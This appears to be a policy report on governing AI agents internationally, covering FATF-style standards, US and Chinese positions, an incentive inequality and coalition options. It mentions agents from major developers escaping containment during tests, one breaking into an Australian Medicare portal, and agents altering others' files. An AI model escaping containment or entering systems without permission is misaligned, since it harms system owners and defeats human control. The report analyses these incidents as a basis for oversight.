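The existing rules are weakest on containment during tests, which is when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped. Duplicate reports are easier to deal with, because governments could accept one form based on the OECD's criteria and let the registry forward it to everyone entitled to a copy.

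Keeping the companies from controlling the standards would be harder. Most people who know how to contain a frontier model work for its developer, and developers will prefer rules they already follow. Federico Fusco wants independent evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest, and the same rule could apply to anyone who drafts a containment standard. The registry would provide another check, because repeated escapes from facilities that met the standard would be strong evidence that the standard was too weak.

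### Would the standards be too weak?

Trager's organisation would assess governments, as FATF does. Members would agree on safety standards and write them into national law. These might include:

- a ban on models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure;
- compulsory monitoring and safety evaluation by outsiders;
- strict oversight wherever AI develops the next generation of AI with little human involvement, and a reliable way to stop the process.

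The organisation would certify countries that met the standards and publicly name those that did not. Members could then refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains ran through badly regulated countries. They could also withhold advanced chips, cloud services and their best models. Trager's examples include Dutch chipmaking machines, German optical equipment and South Korean memory. The organisation would not send inspectors into companies, but cloud providers and leading developers would supply it with data.

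Trager argues that compliance would be easy to check. To find out whether the United States requires incident reports, for example, reviewers could read American laws and executive orders without visiting the country. They could confirm that a law exists this way, but it would be much harder to tell whether anyone enforces it, and enforcement is also the weak point of FATF's system. A government could pass an excellent law on incident reports and never ask a developer for one.

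Data from cloud providers would partly address this objection. It could reveal a large training run that a government had failed to notice, but not a trading firm that gives its agent too many permissions. The organisation could also start with modest standards and tighten them later. FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, far faster than governments could have amended a treaty. Trager's estimate of a few months is plausible for a founding declaration, but reviews of how well each country applies the standards would take longer, as FATF's do.

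A declaration would also allow a different membership from a UN treaty. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but is not a UN member, and Trager lists it among the places that could withhold supplies. China would probably object to its joining. However, the founders choose the first standards, and countries that join later have to accept them. Ramos criticises the OECD's AI partnership for this. It has 46 members and is open to others, but new members must endorse principles that many of them had no part in writing.

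### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Scientists can estimate how often agents will do damage, but the estimate does not settle how much damage people should accept. If agents wrongly altered someone else's files once in every 10,000 jobs and did a million jobs a day, about 100 owners would find damaged files every day. A government whose companies sell the agents might accept this damage in return for cheaper office work, while one whose citizens own the files might not.

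Most countries have no frontier developer, and they have the clearest complaint about the present arrangement. Parliamentarians for Global Action points out that their governments are building AI into public services and critical infrastructure without any say over how companies design or release it. Balakrishnan wants every state to have a meaningful stake in an agreement, including those without advanced models or large armies. These countries already take part in some technical work. At a June meeting of the ITU committee that writes security standards, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank. But attendance does not show who drafted the texts, and a small delegation can follow only a few of the committee's projects.

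Giving every country an equal vote would not guarantee that countries apply what they adopt. Nearly every country adopted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, but Ramos says they have applied it unevenly, especially its commitments to transparency and accountability. Equal votes would also give Iceland, with about 400,000 people, the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

Legislators argue that they should have a formal role in shaping and scrutinising any UN agreement. In democracies, voters chose them, and most countries need a parliament's approval to turn a treaty into law. If legislators see the text only after diplomats have finished it, they can do little except accept or reject it. Their weakness is that, like national regulators, they answer to the public at home.

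Some campaigners want to ask citizens directly. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, wants global citizens' assemblies on AI and a parliamentary assembly at the UN. Organisers of a citizens' assembly normally choose members by lottery, adjust the selection to match the population, and give members time to question experts before they make recommendations.

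Such an assembly would not depend on elections or on companies' money, and its members would have a developer at home to protect only if they happened to be drawn from a country that has one. But a lottery would weight countries very differently from a UN vote. In an assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to the world's population, India and China would have about 17 or 18 members each and the United States about four. Australia would have less than a one-in-three chance of having any. Organisers also choose the experts and the questions, which can influence the answers. A global assembly of 100 people met to discuss climate change in 2021, and governments were free to ignore its recommendations.

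AI companies say they don't want the final word. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council in September that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Until another body has the authority, OpenAI decides when its own models are safe enough to test or sell.

Distinguishing agents that a country has admitted from those that enter without permission resolves part of the disagreement. Australia's parliament can decide which agents Australian firms may use, and it can accept more or less risk than Singapore's. It had no such choice about the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because nobody in Australia had hired or approved that agent. Countries that could suffer such a break-in therefore have the strongest claim to a vote on containment and warnings, whether or not they have an AI developer. If a small group of AI-producing states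 founded the new body and wrote those standards first, other governments would again have to accept a risk they had not chosen.

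## Would the leading AI states take part, and what could be done without them?

The United States and China would probably stay out of any organisation with binding powers for now, although they have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither President Donald Trump nor President Xi Jinping signed the Call for Control. Other countries could still set conditions for selling agents in their markets and make their own systems harder to break into, but they could not supervise what developers build and test in those two countries.

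### What Washington has accepted

American policy relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page text describes four layers of control:

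- The company monitors what its models can do and keeps them from hacking other systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The auditor's report, which would interest a foreign regulator most, goes to the company's own board.

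The government also reviews some models itself. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give federal officials up to a month before release to examine their most advanced systems for national security risks, as Newsday (2026) reports. The framework for these reviews was still confidential in September, so other governments had no way to tell what an American clearance meant. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocacy organisations, asked Trump that month to publish the framework.

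Trump has rejected international limits on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He added that "we have to watch it". The White House wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", as quoted in Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

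Congress may push for stricter rules. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes, and one Democratic representative has called for a pause in advanced AI development. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### What Beijing has accepted

Xi sounds more willing. He told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", in the words of China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China also founded WAICO, and its foreign ministry says it opposes closed, exclusive groupings of countries.

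None of these statements offers foreign officials access to a Chinese developer. Chatham House, a British think tank, believes that China cannot accept verification if it means showing outsiders confidential model weights and training processes. If that is right, China supports global governance in general but would refuse the kind of verification that supervisors need most. An Australian official seeking an agent's logs might have no more success in Beijing than in Washington.

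### The channel between the two

The most concrete result so far came from a September summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe nearly the same two steps: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident wasn't deliberate. A hotline would help only if the two sides had agreed on what counts as an incident and who answers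 the call, and neither announcement settled those questions.

In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The channel was not yet working in mid-November. Senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly, according to a Reuters report relayed in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

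Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, so the only detailed account comes from the US side. The leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The channel is bilateral, so it would give Australia no warning, though it could still help other countries indirectly. Before the US government can warn China about an American developer's agents, the developer has to tell the US government, which could then also warn anyone else affected.

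### When does it pay to join?

Suppose a group of countries sets up an organisation with safety standards and restricts AI trade with states that fail to meet them. A government thinking only of its own interests would join if

**p × M + H > C + A**

where

- **M** is what the state would lose if members cut it off from their markets and supplies;
- **p** is the chance that they would really do so;
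- **H** is the harm from AI that the state would suffer by staying out and could avoid by joining;
- **C** is the cost of complying with the standards;
- **A** is the advantage that joining would give to its rivals.

The figures below are invented only to show how the terms interact, and dollar amounts are in billions a year. At the start, M is 60 and p is 25%, so the expected loss of trade is 15.

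| Situation | p × M | H | C | A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 25 < 45, stays out |
| Trager's trade restrictions raise p to 90% | 54 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 64 > 45, joins |
| The same, but the state can replace half of what it would lose | 27 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 37 < 45, stays out |
| Its main rival joins too, and verification of the kind in the Call for Control works | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 25 > 15, joins |
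| The agreement covers only incident warnings, with no trade penalties | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 > 2, joins |

With these numbers, the threat alone is enough to make the state join once p passes about 58%. The state would also join without a stronger threat if its rival did. If the United States and China were both in this position, each could prefer an agreement that included the other and still stay out, because neither wants to join first. Verification helps because it lets each government check that the other has really joined. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) considered it too soon to tell whether a verification-based system was more feasible than stopping the spread of AI to new states or giving one international body a monopoly.

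The last row may explain why the two governments accepted an incident channel but refused limits on development, since giving a warning takes little effort and gives away little.

Mutual recognition would lower C, and the registry proposed in the scientists' letter would give governments better evidence about H. Singapore's convention could change any of the terms, depending on what negotiators write into it.

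H is lower for a home state than for the world, since the state's government may not count damage abroad. A is hard to measure. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race with China is not worth running. If they are right, A is much smaller than American officials assume. But governments act on their own estimates, and the Action Plan shows the US government's estimate in 2025.

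### Could markets and chips bring them in?

Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of AI development, but thinks both would probably join a standard-setting organisation, especially if their trading partners did. Neither country makes frontier AI alone, since even American chip designers depend on foreign factories and machines. He also notes that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for safety treaties, so their companies might not oppose such an organisation at home.

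Chatham House doubts that either country would take part. The United States hosts most of the leading developers and can regulate them through its own laws, so it has no incentive to accept limits from abroad. Smaller countries worry about losing access to American technology and have become less keen on strict rules. The think tank therefore expects lasting international governance to emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than cooperating. A crisis would raise H in the inequality, and the incidents of 2026 seem to have raised it enough for voluntary accords and a hotline, but not for binding limits.

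A further difficulty for Trager is that Washington has been organising the same suppliers. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration calls for coordinated action against "economic coercion" and "supply chain disruptions". Washington would surely accuse South Korea of both if it withheld memory chips to make Congress pass a safety law.

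China is harder to pressure with chips because American export controls already deny it the most advanced ones, whether or not it joins. The threat of withholding them would work only if joining restored China's supply, and the United States would have to agree to that. On 16 November the Commerce Department instead tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres.

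In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir of Deakin University argues that such controls have failed to stop China. He writes that within a year of the US tightening its rules, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making seven-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent. This is evidence that China can replace part of M, as in the third row of the table, but not that the controls had no effect. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to *Foreign Affairs*.

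Amir is also arguing mainly against a pause in AI development, which would burden both countries far more than a duty to report incidents. He prefers restraints that benefit a country even if its rivals ignore them, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force and keeping a direct line open in a crisis. For these restraints, A in the inequality is close to zero. Such restraints are a sound basis for a first agreement with the two powers, but they leave out most of what a supervisor of commercial agents needs.

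### What happened in earlier agreements

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for trade pressure. Its members stopped importing ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the agreement, which made staying out more expensive, and in 1990 they created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. But the United States supported the protocol from the start, as it did FATF, so it helped apply the pressure in both cases.

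The global minimum tax shows what can happen when the United States is the target. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed, through the OECD, that large companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. If a company's home country did not collect it, others could collect the difference from the company's subsidiaries, so a government that stayed out would gain little. Trump withdrew American support on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Republicans in Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used this rule. That June, the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from the rule, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax.

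Many countries still apply the tax agreement's minimum to profits earned within their borders, including those of American subsidiaries, so IPS Journal's description of the agreement as having unravelled is a little too strong. The part that failed depended on taxing American companies' profits elsewhere.

The EU had a similar experience with airlines. From 2012 it tried to charge them for the carbon emissions of entire flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and Congress passed a law that let the American government do the same. The EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights within the year but kept it for flights inside Europe, where foreign airlines also have to pay it.

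These cases suggest that a coalition should not rely on trade threats to change American or Chinese policy. Rules that each member can enforce on its own territory are much more likely to last.

### What other countries could do by themselves

The most useful common rule would make prompt reporting a condition of sale. Any developer that sold agents or models in a member country would have to tell that country promptly if one of its agents entered a system there without permission, even during an internal test abroad. OpenAI has customers in Australia, so such a rule could have covered the Medicare case. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, Australia would have heard almost four weeks before OpenAI's email arrived. Members could also require developers to provide a contact who answers at night and to keep logs for a fixed period.

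Developers might accept a condition of sale even if their governments disapproved. Chatham House notes that most of the major ones have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed the Paris pledge of November, promising ways to shut their systems down, although a French safety group complained that the pledge lacked enforcement (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Developers would find a condition of sale harder to ignore than a pledge of this kind.

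Members would not need identical laws. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, draws on 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and finds that they agree on what AI rules should achieve but differ on how to achieve it. For example, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects a decision about them, whereas the Asia-Pacific forum APEC emphasises keeping humans in charge of the decision. He proposes that governments accept each other's rules when they give equivalent protection.

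Policy documents often agree on broad aims, but this does not show that two countries' rules would stop an agent equally fast. The coalition could define equivalence by measurable results, such as how many hours pass before a warning arrives. This would also let it accept a good American reporting law without asking the United States to join anything.

The network has already run a joint testing exercise on agents without the United States. Members could test any model they can buy or download for free, including many Chinese ones, and share the cost. They would still have little money compared with the developers. Britain set aside £100 million over two years for its institute, which Chatham House says is less than major private laboratories spend in a week.

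Members could also pool their incident reports and help each other stop agents. If the Singapore trading firm didn't answer the phone, Australia could ask Singaporean officials to find the firm's managers.

Securing its own systems would protect a country more directly than any of this. Governments can fix known flaws, limit how many files an outside login may change, and make sure somebody reads the inbox for security reports. They don't need permission from anyone abroad to do so. These measures also work against criminals and against agents built on downloaded models, which no condition of sale would cover.

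A coalition's rules might later spread to countries that refused them at first. Turbov points out that the OECD's AI principles were the voluntary work of a limited group in 2019, and that the G20 had endorsed them by 2024. If Chatham House is right that a crisis will force governments to act, officials will need a text to start from, and one already in use would have an advantage.

### Where a coalition's reach ends

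A coalition without the United States and China could not supervise development and testing there. Its officials could not enter a laboratory in California or Shanghai, question the engineers, check that a test was cut off from the internet, or order the company to stop it. The coalition's strongest penalty would be to ban the company's products in member countries, which would not stop the test.

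A willing company might not be free to cooperate. The US government could tell developers to withhold information from a coalition, as it told them in September to withhold new models from Britain's institute. China could do the same.

Members would also suffer from their own penalties. A country that banned the leading American models would take them away from its own hospitals, banks and software companies, and Washington could respond by restricting chip exports. A US rule of 16 November already requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Developers know this, so a coalition would be more believable if it threatened something small, such as barring one product from government contracts until the company handed over its incident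 reports.

How much these limits matter depends on the kind of incident. In the example of the overwritten files, a coalition that included Singapore, Australia and Ireland could stop the agent, secure most of the evidence and hold the trading firm responsible. It would lack only the developer's records. In the Medicare case, almost everything except the damaged portal was at OpenAI. Coalition members could have demanded an earlier warning and made the portal harder to enter, but only OpenAI or the American authorities could have stopped the agent before it reached it.
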